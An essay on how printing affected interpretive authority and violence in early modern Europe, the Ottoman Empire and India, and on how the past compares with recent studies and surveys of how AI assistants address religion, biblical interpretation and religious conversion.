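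The estimate for the book is weaker than it first looks. The first measure is the same for all 553 cities in any given year, so it can only show that first trials were more common in periods when printers had recently issued more copies. Anything else that changed over those periods could be the cause. The second measure differs from city to city, and it shows no effect. Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that books travel, so distance from the press is a poor guide to who read them, and that their source lists editions but not how many copies reached each place. These are fair explanations for the weak evidence, but they don't strengthen it.

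Printers may also have been responding to demand. Doten-Snitker and colleagues doubt it, because only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held trials, and three of those held none after 1489. But printers sold well beyond their own cities, so the demand may have come from elsewhere. And if the book caused trials, one might expect some in the cities where it was easiest to buy.

The evidence that the book fed violence is stronger in particular places. Nuremberg's council was consulting it by 1489, and in the 1580s officials in Trier used it explicitly to justify and run their trials. Magistrates had reason to trust it. The book carried a papal bull against witchcraft, an imperial decree and an endorsement from the theologians of Cologne, although some historians suspect that Kramer forged part of the endorsement. Church authorities who knew Kramer's work had obstructed his earlier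 campaigns, and he promoted the book partly as a reproach to them. Distant magistrates saw the official documents but didn't know about this dispute.

Here printing gave courts across the Empire, both Protestant and Catholic, the same mistaken account of witches instead of fragmenting authority. The account carried what looked like the highest approval available. Ordinary rules of evidence might have exposed the mistake, but Kramer told judges to relax them and endorsed torture and hearsay. A woman under torture would often confess to whatever the theory predicted, and each confession looked like more evidence that the book was right.

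### Churches competing for believers

In *Witch Trials*, Leeson and Russ (2017) offer a rival explanation that does not involve books. They argue that Catholic and Protestant authorities prosecuted witches to attract believers. People feared witches, so prosecuting them advertised a church's power to protect the public from the devil. On this account, a church that was secure had no need to advertise and could go after heretics directly. Portugal, for example, executed seven witches in all.

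The advertising seems to have influenced rival churches, too. At Christmas 1628, Protestants at Wertheim petitioned their count for more witch prosecutions, noting that Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg were already rooting out the "weed". The accused mostly belonged to the same church as their accusers, so the trials were not simply a way of killing religious opponents.

Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people prosecuted in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. There are no figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so they measured competition by counting 424 battles in the wars of religion between 1522 and 1654. In their simplest comparison, each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people on trial. This fell to 3% when they compared each country only with itself and removed changes common to all of Europe. Battles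 did not predict trials one or two decades earlier, which is consistent with competition being the cause. Bad weather, a popular explanation, had no clear effect.

However, battles are a rough measure of competition because they also bring hunger, disease and the collapse of ordinary courts. Some countries fit the theory badly. Switzerland had four of the battles and nearly 9,800 of the people tried, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and 369 people tried. The pattern is stranger among cities, where Doten-Snitker and colleagues found that battles across the region raised the odds of a first trial but battles nearby lowered them. The regional and nearby measures overlap, so each is hard to interpret alone. The trial records in that study come from Leeson and Russ, so the two studies share any gaps in coverage.

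Leeson and Russ have no measure of printing, so they cannot rule it out as a cause of the trials. If printing helped to create the rival churches, as Rubin's study of early presses suggests, it may be responsible for some of the effect they credit to competition. But their dates are evidence against the *Malleus* as the main cause. Printers had issued about half its editions by 1520, when trials were still rare, and issued no more until 1574, after prosecutions had begun to climb steeply around 1555. Old copies were still in libraries, but the reprints seem to be at least partly a response to a hunt that was already under way.

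### Print and the wars of religion

The wars that followed the Reformation killed far more people than the witch trials. Newberry's *Religious Wars in Early Modern Europe* lists the Schmalkaldic War in Germany (1546–47), the French Wars of Religion (1562–98), the Dutch revolt against Spain (1568–1648) and the Thirty Years' War (1618–48). Printers published much about these wars, including an anonymous song of 1546 that urged Protestant mercenaries to fight "against the pope's idolatry and Spain's murderousness", and a serial called *The Swedish Intelligencer*, in which English readers could follow the Lutheran king of Sweden's campaigns in the 1630s.

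Songs and newsletters show that people used print once they were fighting. They may have kept soldiers willing and taxpayers patient, but this is a weaker claim than saying print started the wars. Newberry gives more weight to the tie between religion and politics. Rulers had taken charge of their churches, and many came to treat the wrong faith as treason, so a disagreement about doctrine became a question of loyalty. Politics could also override doctrine. In the Thirty Years' War, Catholic France first paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the Catholic emperor, then joined the war on Sweden's side.

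Geography also complicates the link between printing and violence. Venice, Rome and Milan were among Europe's busiest printing cities, yet Leeson and Russ count only fifteen battles in Italy and eight in Spain, against 104 in Germany. No prince with an army took up a rival creed in Italy.

There is good evidence that printing spread ideas. Historians can count editions, trace reprints from city to city and find officials consulting the book. The evidence that this led to violence is weaker. Print probably widened the Peasants' War, and it may have helped witch trials to spread, though the measured effect is modest and other explanations remain possible. The link to the wars of religion is the weakest, because it rests on examples of propaganda and the fact that printing came first, with no comparison of cities like Rubin's to support it. Print may have been an indirect cause of those wars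 by helping to create rival churches, but many cities changed their religion without a war.

### Deciding who decides

The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 left the choice of church to each prince and did not require either side to give up its reading of scripture. If the armies had been fighting over disputed readings, peace should have required agreement about them.

The treaty's weaknesses also concerned jurisdiction. It did not cover Calvinists, whose churches were growing quickly, and it required a Catholic bishop who ruled a territory to give it up if he turned Protestant, a rule that Lutherans never accepted. When the archbishop of Cologne converted in the 1580s and tried to keep his lands, Catholic troops drove him out. Other princes worked to convert their neighbours' territories, since a change of ruler could still change a whole population's church.

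The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, removed most of that incentive. In most of the Empire, it restored the public religion each territory had on 1 January 1624, whatever its prince might believe later. Religious minorities kept the rights they had held on that date, and those without any could still worship at home. Calvinists gained legal recognition. In the imperial assembly, Catholics and Protestants would discuss religious questions separately and settle them by agreement, so neither could outvote the other.

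Pope Innocent X declared the Peace of Westphalia "null, void, invalid, evil, unjust", but the governments that had signed it ignored him. Prosecutions for witchcraft fell sharply around the same time. Leeson and Russ attribute the fall to the treaty, which they say ended most of the competition between churches, but judges were also growing more sceptical of the evidence.

Catholics and Protestants kept disagreeing about papal authority and the Eucharist, and printers kept selling books about both. In 1697 the elector of Saxony, whose predecessor had sheltered Luther, became a Catholic to become king of Poland. Under the old rule that a prince chose his territory's religion, he could have tried to make Saxony Catholic too. His subjects stayed Lutheran, and his conversion caused no war.

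## How rulers and churches tried to limit who could interpret

The German settlements of 1555 and 1648 let rival readings stand and settled who ruled where. Other authorities tried to prevent rival readings by controlling who could read a text, comment on it or print it. Their rules are the closest historical precedents for an AI company that has its assistant refuse to interpret some texts, though nobody goes to prison when an assistant refuses, and the text remains available.

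### Reading by rank in England

Henry VIII broke with the pope in the early 1530s, and in 1538 his government told every parish church to buy a Bible in English. Ryrie (2021), in *England's Protestant Reformation*, attributes this to Henry's naive belief that other readers would find the king's supremacy over the Church in it, as he had. Many drew other conclusions, and in May 1543 Parliament passed the Act for the Advancement of True Religion. In the preamble, Parliament complained that the "lower sort" had picked up "naughty and erroneous opinions" from scripture and were quarrelling over them.

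The Act banned the translation by William Tyndale, whom the authorities in the Netherlands had executed in 1536, and ordered owners of other English Bibles to cut out or blot out the notes. Permission to read what remained depended on rank and sex. The Alexander S. Lawson Archive, a collection on the history of printing, quotes the main categories:

| Reader | What the Act allowed |
|---|---|
| "every nobleman, and gentleman being a householder" | Reading to his family, or having a servant read to them, in the house, orchard or garden |
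| "every merchant-man, being a householder", and other men not in the last row | Reading privately to himself |
| "noblewomen and gentlewomen" | Reading "to themselves alone, and not to others" |
| All other women, and "artificers, prentices, journeymen, serving-men of the degrees of yomen or under", small farmers and labourers | Nothing |

Anyone who read scripture when forbidden to do so risked a month in prison. In the same month as the ban, the government also issued the King's Book, an official statement of doctrine. Its preface said that ordinary people needed to hear scripture taught but had no duty to read it.

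A law against reading at home is hard to enforce, and Ryrie calls Henry's restrictions "rather ineffective". The Act required even noblewomen to read alone, but Catherine Parr, who married Henry that July, studied scripture with her ladies, according to Spartacus Educational's *The Act for the Advancement of the True Religion*. A Gloucestershire shepherd named Robert Williams wrote in his copy of a history book that he had bought it when shepherds were forbidden to read the Testament. In December 1545 Henry complained to Parliament that people "jangled" the word of God in every alehouse and tavern.

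Earlier that year the bishop of London's chancellor had rebuked Anne Askew, a Lincolnshire gentlewoman, for discussing scripture, saying that St Paul forbade women to talk of the word of God. Askew replied that Paul meant preaching in church, and asked how many women the chancellor had seen in a pulpit. He admitted he had seen none. The chancellor had relied on a verse to stop her interpreting scripture, but she disputed its meaning. The government burned her in 1546 for her views on the Eucharist.

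Henry died in January 1547, and that November the first Parliament of his son, Edward VI, repealed the Act. The new Protestant government still tried to guide how people understood the Bible. It told parishes to buy an English version of Erasmus's *Paraphrases*, which retold the Gospels with explanations, and gave the clergy set sermons to read aloud.

A century later the philosopher Thomas Hobbes blamed private readers for the English Civil War. *Behemoth*, a dialogue he wrote in the 1660s, complains that once the Bible was in English, "every boy and wench" who could read it thought they spoke with God. People who judged scripture for themselves stopped deferring to bishops, and preachers could then turn them against a king who upheld the bishops. Hobbes preferred to discipline the universities, which trained the preachers, rather than bring back the old law. *Behemoth* argues that the Bible's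 plain passages teach faith and good morals so well that forbidding people to read them would do great damage.

Hobbes had supported the king, and his account leaves out the king's role in starting the crisis. In 1637 Charles I tried to impose a new prayer book on Scotland, and the Scots took up arms. Private reading may have supplied many of the rebels' arguments, but the king's attempt to enforce religious uniformity set off the fighting.

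### Trent and the Index

In 1545, Catholic bishops began meeting at Trent to answer the Protestants. Their decree of April 1546, as translated in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The Council of Trent* (1995), made the Latin Vulgate the authentic text for public teaching. To "restrain petulant spirits", it also forbade people to rely on their own skill to interpret scripture, in matters of faith and morals, in ways that contradicted the sense the Church had held or the unanimous agreement of the Church Fathers, the early Christian theologians. The ban covered even interpretations that nobody meant to publish. Bishops were to report offenders, and printers needed a licence for books on sacred subjects.

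This rule still left room for interpretation. It excluded readings that contradicted the Church's, but there were many verses on which the Church had never ruled and the Fathers had disagreed. The bishops also couldn't agree on whether lay people should have the Bible in their own language, so the decree left that open.

The 1564 Index of prohibited books opened with ten rules, reproduced in Fordham University's *Ten Rules Concerning Prohibited Books*. To read a Bible in an everyday language, a lay person needed written permission from a bishop or inquisitor, who would first consult the person's priest or confessor. The stated reason was that unrestricted access to these Bibles did more harm than good because people were rash. Nobody could read a New Testament translated by a leading heretic such as Luther, on the grounds that "great danger and little usefulness" came of it. Permitted Bibles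 could keep their notes once a Catholic theology faculty or the Inquisition had removed the suspect passages.

The decree set out which interpretations Catholics should avoid, and the Index made Catholics less likely to encounter them. Much of the enforcement took place in confession. Anyone who read a vernacular Bible without permission could not receive absolution until they handed it over, so the rule could affect believers whose houses would never be searched. It relied on the reader's conscience, which the English Act of 1543 hardly tried to do.

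The rule's effect varied by country. Rome tightened it in 1596, and for roughly two centuries after the 1560s hardly any Italian printer issued a complete Catholic Bible in Italian. The Church made more concessions where Protestants were close by. English Catholic exiles published a New Testament in 1582, with long notes against Protestant readings, and a Jesuit's Polish Bible followed in 1599.

The decree also affected science. In 1615 Paolo Antonio Foscarini, a Carmelite friar, argued that scripture was compatible with the earth's motion around the sun. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine replied that Trent forbade readings against the common agreement of the Fathers, who had all taken the relevant verses to mean that the sun moves. Trent's rule concerned faith and morals, but Bellarmine applied it to astronomy because he held that anything scripture asserts is a matter of faith. He allowed that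 a proof of the earth's motion would require great care in explaining those verses, but he doubted that one existed. The Church banned Foscarini's book in 1616.

Rome began to relax the limits on vernacular Bibles in 1757 and abolished the Index in 1966.

### Justinian's ban on commentary

The bishops at Trent were defending an ancient text that people already read in different ways, but the Roman emperor Justinian could restrict the interpretation of a new text from the start. In 533, in Constantinople, he issued the Digest, which his commissioners had made by cutting nearly two thousand books by earlier jurists to about a twentieth of their length. *Concerning the Confirmation of the Digest*, the law that brought it into force, forbade anyone to write commentaries on it. Justinian said that earlier commentators had confused the law with their conflicting opinions. Offenders would face the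 penalty for forgery, and officials would destroy their books. Anyone who found a passage doubtful was to ask the emperor.

The ban exempted only word-for-word translations of the text into Greek and short notes pointing to related passages. Justinian evidently thought the notes were safe because they added no opinion.

The historian Edward Gibbon noticed that the Digest was itself largely made of commentary. In his account, jurists who were private citizens had written on Rome's old laws until their commentaries "succeeded to the authority of the text", and Justinian gave those commentaries the force of law. Justinian then tried to stop new commentaries from taking over the authority of the Digest.

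Interpretation continued anyway, partly because of language. Most of the Digest was in Latin, while students in the eastern law schools mostly spoke Greek, and a word-for-word translation of a technical argument is hard to follow. Professors lectured with Greek summaries and explanations, which students wrote down. Copies of such notes later filled the margins of the *Basilica*, the Greek code that Byzantine emperors issued around 900. Referring questions to the emperor also worked badly, because he had to answer every hard one himself. In 543 Justinian told judges to stop sending him questions before they gave judgment.

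Scholars disagree about whether the professors broke the law. Falcone's *The Prohibition of Commentaries* (2014) stresses that the ban covered only the Digest, not Justinian's other law books. Falcone's *Ancora sul divieto giustinianeo di commentarii al Digesto* adds that the ban concerned the use of the Digest in court and was not aimed at law teachers, and suggests that the forbidden commentaries were marginal notes in the manuscripts. If so, the lectures were legal, and the ban failed more slowly than historians used to think.

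It still failed in western Europe. Scholars at Bologna began teaching from the Digest around 1100, and in the thirteenth century Accursius gathered the school's notes on Justinian's books into a standard commentary of nearly 97,000 entries. Lawyers had a saying that what the gloss does not recognise, the court does not recognise. Judges relied on the commentary because the text alone did not explain how a sixth-century rule applied to the dispute before them.

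### Why Muslim printing came late to the Ottoman Empire

The printing bans that many histories attribute to Ottoman sultans in 1485 and 1515 are a rumour, according to *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017). European writers started the rumour, nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted it, and twentieth-century historians turned it into accepted fact. No text of either decree has surfaced. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the end of the fifteenth century, and in 1588 Sultan Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants who imported books printed in Arabic.

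Muslims in the empire nevertheless went almost three centuries without printing in Arabic script. İbrahim Müteferrika opened the first Turkish-Muslim press in 1727 with the support of Sultan Ahmed III, as Titleman recounts in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*. The sultan's decree limited the press to secular works and left the Qur'an and other religious texts to copyists, according to Khabar Keslan's *Pluralism's Imprint*. Ottoman Muslims did not print religious works with permission until after 1800, according to Ayers's *Early Muslim Printing*.

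*The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) offers an economic explanation for the Ottoman restrictions on printing. A ruler can collect taxes more cheaply if his subjects think he rules by right. In the Ottoman Empire, much of this legitimacy came from religious scholars, whose standing depended on their control of religious learning. Mass printing would have weakened the scholars, and the sultan would have lost more than he gained. Firearms posed no such threat, which would explain why the Ottomans adopted them quickly. In Europe, the Church had become much less useful to rulers as a source of legitimacy more than a century before Gutenberg, so they had little reason to restrict the press. The Ottomans allowed printing in Arabic script in the eighteenth century, once the sultans had found other sources of legitimacy.

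The theory fits two facts well. The sultans allowed Jewish printing, which posed no threat to Muslim scholars, and the decree of 1727 kept out of print exactly the books on which those scholars' authority rested. The theory does not depend on the legendary bans being real, since heavy regulation or a ruler's known disapproval would have had the same effect. But it relies on inferring the sultans' motives from what they allowed, and that pattern has other possible causes. Titleman lists opposition from scribes, a lack of buyers and the difficulty of printing Arabic, whose letters change shape with their position in a word.

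Some evidence points to weak demand. Istanbul's presses produced only about 13,000 copies between 1727 and 1800, far fewer than printers had made of Luther's early writings in three years. But the comparison is unfair to the Ottomans, because the books that sold in Germany were religious, and Müteferrika could not print religious books.

Some Ottomans may simply have thought that print was wrong for scripture. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes an early European account saying that they believed their sacred books "would no longer be scriptures if they were printed". Schwartz thinks historians have trusted this kind of outsider's report too readily.

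### The scholars who printed

In India, Muslim scholars took up printing themselves. According to Mawani (2021), in *Print Technology, Colonial Interests, and the Shāh jo Risālo*, Muslim printing began there in the 1820s, and tens of thousands of religious texts were on the market by the end of the century.

The historian Francis Robinson used India to explain both the long delay and its end. A Muslim student traditionally learned a book by reading it aloud to a teacher, who explained what the text left unclear. The teacher then gave the student a licence to teach it, which listed the chain of teachers back to the author. A printed book could reach people who had no such teacher. Robinson (1993) therefore argues in *Technology and Religious Change* that printing struck at "the very heart of Islamic systems for the transmission of knowledge".

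Scholars accepted the risk because British rule seemed more dangerous. Muslims no longer had a Muslim state to protect their faith, and Christian missionaries were printing tracts against it. The scholars wanted ordinary believers to know Islam well enough to preserve it themselves, so they translated the Qur'an and other central texts into Urdu and printed cheap guides to correct practice.

Robinson argues that traditional scholars weakened their own authority by making religious texts available in Urdu, because readers could then interpret them without a scholar present. Abul A'la Mawdudi, a journalist who stood apart from the traditional scholars, wrote one of the most widely read Qur'an commentaries of the twentieth century and founded an Islamist party in 1941. In *Crisis of Authority*, Robinson (2023) extends the argument to the whole Muslim world, arguing that lay interpreters and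 new methods of interpretation have fragmented religious authority over two centuries.

Muhammad Qasim Zaman, a historian of Islam, thinks the scholars fared better. Print also let them publish learned commentaries, reach followers far from their schools and speak on public affairs, and they remain influential in South Asia. Both accounts can be right. A scholar with a hundred thousand readers instead of a hundred pupils has more influence, even if those readers also buy Mawdudi's books. The scholars lost their near-monopoly, but they might have lost more by leaving print to the missionaries.

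### The physicians' recipe book

In London, an outsider published a text belonging to the physicians. The College of Physicians decided who could practise medicine in and around the city, and could fine or imprison those without its licence. The official reason was safety, and an Act of 1511 had complained of "smiths, weavers and women" attempting cures. But Parliament had doubts about leaving medicine to the professionals, and in 1543, in the same session that restricted Bible reading, it let anyone with a knowledge of herbs treat sores, swellings and a few other complaints.

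In 1618 the College of Physicians issued the *Pharmacopoeia Londinensis*, a Latin book of recipes that apothecaries had to follow. Nicholas Culpeper, who had trained as an apothecary and treated the poor in Spitalfields, translated it as *A physicall directory* in 1649, after the Crown's censorship had collapsed. The translation's title page described the original as the book by which apothecaries "are strictly commanded to make all their physick". A later edition, the *London dispensatory* of 1654, advertised a typeface chosen to keep the price within "the poores purse".

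The Latin book Culpeper translated told apothecaries how to make each medicine but generally not what it was for, so a patient who could read the recipe still needed a physician to know when to take it. In his translation, Culpeper added what each medicine was for. He also added his opinions of the College, and accused priests of deceiving people about their souls, physicians about their bodies and lawyers about their property.

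Sanderson (1999), in *Nicholas Culpeper and The Book Trade*, shows that English readers could already buy a range of medical books before 1649. Culpeper's innovation was to subject the profession's own official text to "caustic commentary". The physicians lost control of the information, but they kept their legal privileges for another half-century. In 1704 the House of Lords ruled for William Rose, an apothecary whom the College of Physicians had prosecuted for treating a butcher. Apothecaries could then advise patients as well as sell to them.

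Wider access did not improve the medicine. The College's list of ingredients included human skull, and Culpeper told his readers that powdered skull helped with palsy and epilepsy.

### Bibles that promised to explain themselves

Culpeper replaced the physicians' advice with his own commentary, while some publishers in the early United States offered readers a Bible that seemed to need no commentator. They filled the margins with cross-references, which point from one verse to others on the same subject, and sold concordances, which list the places where each word occurs. A reader who found a verse hard could look up easier ones instead of asking a minister. Christianity Today's *Why Do We Want AI to Interpret Scripture?* gives the example of Brown's *Self-Interpreting Bible*, which appeared in an American edition in 1792. John Brown was a Scottish Presbyterian minister, and despite its title,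 his Bible also contained explanatory notes and "evangelical reflections".

The historian Seth Perry doubts that such Bible aids were neutral. In *Bible Culture and Authority in the Early United States* (2018), he argues that early Americans claimed to look to the Bible alone for authority, but that the Bible "was never, ever alone". Concordances and references encouraged what he calls "indexical", "discontinuous" and "citational" reading, in which people moved between single verses instead of following a story or an argument from start to finish.

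Perry's most serious example concerns slavery. In Genesis 9, Noah curses Canaan, the son of Ham, to be a servant. Study Bibles and concordances linked this passage to Joshua 9:23, where Joshua condemns a local people to cut wood and carry water, and to 1 Kings 9:20–21, where Solomon makes forced labourers of the peoples left in the land, who remained so "unto this day". Readers who followed the links found a curse that seemed to continue into the present, and defenders of slavery taught that it fell on Africans, though none of the three passages mentions them. An editor could as easily have linked slavery to Exodus 21:16, which sets the death penalty for kidnapping a man and selling him, and that link would also have looked like scripture explaining scripture.

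Even a concordance, which lists words mechanically without anyone choosing the verses, can favour one interpretation, because translators chose the words. A reader of the King James Bible who looks up "rock" to understand Jesus's words to Peter will find Paul's statement that "that Rock was Christ", which favours a common Protestant reading. The entry will not lead to John 1:42, which favours the Catholic one, because the translators wrote "a stone" there. In that verse Jesus gives Simon the name Cephas, the Aramaic for "rock" and the equivalent of "Peter".

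The American Bible Society, which Protestants founded in 1816, promised Bibles "without note or comment" but kept short summaries at the head of each chapter. When the Society revised the summaries in the 1850s, critics accused it of changing the Bible's meaning, and it withdrew the new edition.

Leaving out notes favoured Protestants, though they could see it as fair to everyone. The Catholic Church held that lay readers needed notes, and its standard edition of the Bible included them. In 1843 Philadelphia's school board ruled that Catholic pupils could read from their own Bible in class, but only in an edition without note or comment, so the concession was of little use. The quarrel continued, and rumours that Catholics wanted the Bible out of the schools helped set off riots in 1844 in which at least twenty people died.

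## AI answers on the Bible and everyday moral questions

When people ask AI assistants how to cope with a death or mend a marriage, the answers rarely mention religion. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) argue that this omission isn't neutral, because it makes secular advice the default. They call it "omissive bias", meaning that a model fails to raise a perspective that bears on the question.

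### How often assistants mention religion

Wingate and colleagues put 150 questions to 27 models, once each, without telling the models anything about the user. The questions, such as "How can I get over my depression?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?", avoid religious language. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, itself one of the 27 models, then checked each answer for religious ideas, practices such as prayer, or leaders such as imams. A single superficial mention earned full marks, but only about 8% of the answers passed.

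The researchers asked 1,125 US adults to each rate ten questions on whether they expected an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") through 3 ("maybe") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The table gives results by topic from Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* and, for existential questions, from Deseret News, a Utah newspaper.

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
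|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential questions | 53% | 3% |
| Personal ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

These figures conflict with one of the paper's conclusions. Its summary says that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical troubles such as grief. In the table, religion comes up most often for grief and least often for existential questions, and the paper's results section also puts grief among the higher scores. Models may treat religion as philosophy and neglect its everyday uses, but this study doesn't establish that.

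### How far to trust the gap

The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose their questions. They began with 343 and kept the 150 on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often assistants leave religion out in general. The full set is better evidence for that. Across all 343 questions, models were only slightly more likely to mention religion where people expected it more, with a correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match.

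Even the 343 questions were not a fair sample of moral questions. About 200 came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. From these, the researchers used models to select only questions that probably couldn't be answered well without religion or spirituality. The test therefore relies on a view of what a good answer contains, and that view is in dispute.

The survey has its own problems. Respondents imagined the questions coming up "between two ordinary people", so the survey didn't measure what anyone wants from a chatbot. The instructions described the questions as "ethical, moral or religious", which may have made people think of religion. In the paper's worked examples, an average rating of "maybe" is enough to count as expecting religion. Everyone surveyed was American, and Americans are more religious than people in most other rich countries.

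*Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions*, from the modern Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, raises a more basic doubt about whether mentioning religion improves an answer just because people expect it. One of the 150 questions is "How old is the universe?" By the paper's measure, 65% of people expected religion to come up, but no model mentioned it. GPT-5.4 said the universe is about 13.8 billion years old. Friends discussing the question might well bring up Genesis, but someone who asks an assistant for the universe's age probably just wants a figure.

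In a more convincing example from the paper, a user says they made a lot of mistakes in the past year and asks what to do. GPT-5.4 tells them to sort the mistakes into those they can fix, those that call for an apology and those they can't change. Wingate and colleagues point out that religions have long offered confession, repentance and forgiveness to people in this position. But the answer also suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", which seems to satisfy the scoring rule, and it still scored zero, so the true rate of mentions may be a little higher than published.

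The researchers belong to the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), which joins four religious universities: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint, or Mormon), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). The idea came from the Latter-day Saint church, according to Sinai and Synapses, an organisation that produces a podcast on religion and AI. Latter-day Saint materials supplied 26 of the 150 questions, while no Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist group supplied any. The B. H. Roberts Foundation helped fund the paper, and the foundation's executive director is one of the paper's authors.

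This consortium has an interest in finding that assistants neglect religion, and it helped produce that result by keeping the questions with the widest gaps. It disclosed this choice and published its prompts and survey wording, so readers can allow for it. It is still hard to dismiss the finding that models from ten American, European and Chinese companies seldom suggested a prayer or a pastor when answering questions about grief, guilt and marriage.

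### Bringing up religion unasked

The secular objection is that an AI that brings up religion unasked is proselytising. A widower who asks how to get through the nights hasn't asked for a priest, and a person who left a church that hurt them may find the suggestion painful. DZ Kalman, who hosts the Sinai and Synapses podcast, says Silicon Valley's usual answer is to leave religion out until users state their faith.

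CEFE-AI (2026) told the G20 Interfaith Forum that it is "not a proselytizing effort". David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young, and his colleagues say they want better calibration rather than more religion in every answer. Under their approach, an assistant would recognise when religion is relevant, present it as one possible source of help, and perhaps ask whether the user wants it. Wingate suggested to Sinai and Synapses that an answer could end with a sentence offering religious perspectives. He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on any religion being true, which is that assistants can deepen loneliness by keeping people talking to a machine, and a congregation is somewhere to find other people.

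Calibration is a sensible aim, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model achieves it. The researchers picked questions where they thought religion belonged, and the scoring doesn't penalize unwelcome mentions of it. A model that ended every reply with a Bible verse would score 100%. To test calibration, the researchers would need to add questions where religion is out of place, and users who have said they don't want it mentioned.

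Their argument that secular advice isn't neutral is stronger. An assistant that recommends a therapist but never a rabbi relies on a view about who can help. A one-line offer of religious guidance seems fairer than leaving religion out or preaching, and it takes an uninterested user only a few seconds to read. The offer would have to stay general, because an assistant that named the church and not the mosque would draw the same complaint from someone else.

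Wingate thinks the silence may be an accident of training, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles hardly mention religion. The Wild Hunt asks whether people should take ethical questions to AI at all. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that he asks AI only technical questions, but he called this a luxury available to someone with a family and a supportive congregation.

### Advice on changing religion

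When an assistant talks about religion, it may treat some faiths better than others. To test this, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, another paper from the consortium, told 20 models that the user had belonged to one faith for life and felt drawn to another, then asked for each model's thoughts. They covered all 182 possible conversions among 14 faiths, counting atheism and agnosticism, and collected 3,640 answers.

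GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). To check these scores, six people rated 28 of the answers. GPT-5.4's scores were within a point of their consensus in 88% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 20 models tested, so some of the answers it scored were its own.

The researchers measured a model's preference for a faith by subtracting its average score for leaving that faith from its average score for joining it. If answers averaged 5 for people who wanted to join and 3.5 for people who wanted to leave, the preference would be +1.5. A model that was equally cautious or equally encouraging with everyone would score zero for every faith. Because every move has one faith to leave and one to join, the 14 preferences must add up to zero. If one is positive, at least one other must be negative, so a negative figure doesn't mean that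 the model was hostile.

All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that an answer encouraged joining were 67% lower for the Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it encouraged leaving were 58% higher. On average the models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Grok 4.20 had the strongest preferences. Religion News Service reports that Grok favoured atheists, Jews, Catholics and Protestants, and disfavoured Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists, Bahá'ís and Latter-day Saints. Buddhism averaged close to even only because some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage changing faith, whatever the faith, while the other companies' models tended to encourage it.

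Rewording the question changed the scores but had little effect on how the faiths compared, though the researchers checked this with only three models and four faiths. They also asked every question in English and gave the models no other information about the user. A person who has talked to an assistant for months may get very different advice.

Israelsen and colleagues found no model actively advocating religious change, and they didn't test whether the answers influenced anyone. They also declined to call the differences bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and how much they demand of them. Axios's statement that AI systems "subtly steer" people and BYU's announcement of "clear and consistent biases" both go further than the paper.

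Jehovah's Witnesses are the hardest case. GPT-5.4 told a Protestant who felt drawn to them that people value their strong community and serious Bible study. It then warned of shunning and pressure to conform, and advised the user to explore "very cautiously". The answer scored 2. Witnesses do shun some former members, and a person thinking of joining would want to know that, so an assistant that left it out to be even-handed would serve the user badly.

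Wingate, who did not write this paper, replies that one could list grievances against any religion. He calls the uneven treatment a form of bias that companies should remove. He has a good point if models give warnings about the Witnesses but omit them for similar practices in other religions, but the study didn't check that. A better test would check whether a model mentions a given practice, such as cutting off people who leave, for every faith in which it occurs.

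The web contains plenty of criticism of Jehovah's Witnesses. Wingate suspects that models absorbed it and that no company checked, because nobody complained. In 2021 researchers found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, completed 66% of prompts about Muslims with violent text, compared with 5 to 15% for other groups. Companies worked on prejudice against Muslims and Jews after findings like this. Web text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because different models favour different faiths. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that companies' later training of the models also plays a part.

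### What pastors and churchgoers want

CEFE-AI asked what people expect, but not what they want an assistant to do when Christians disagree about a verse. Barna, a US firm that studies religion, asked that question in surveys of 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. It ran the surveys with Gloo, which sells technology to churches. The table combines figures from Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation* and Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds*.

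| What AI should do with a disputed passage | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main readings without choosing | 60% | 26% |
| Name the best or correct reading | 10% | 26% |
| Give only the most widely accepted reading | 5% | 20% |
| Avoid interpreting the passage | 9% | 19% |

Most pastors want an AI assistant to present a range of views. Among practising Christians, as many want a single answer as want a range. An assistant could instead give only the most widely accepted reading, but which reading that is depends on whom it counts. Catholics make up about half the world's Christians, so an assistant that counts all believers could give a Baptist the Catholic reading of the verse about the rock (Matthew 16:18).

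Few pastors want AI to stay away from disputed Bible passages. Published reports give the share as both 9% and 5% because Barna asked two different questions. When asked how AI should handle differing interpretations, 9% of pastors chose "avoid interpreting", compared with 19% of practising Christians. Barna also asked how AI should handle its own uncertainty about a contested passage, and 5% of pastors said AI should refuse to answer.

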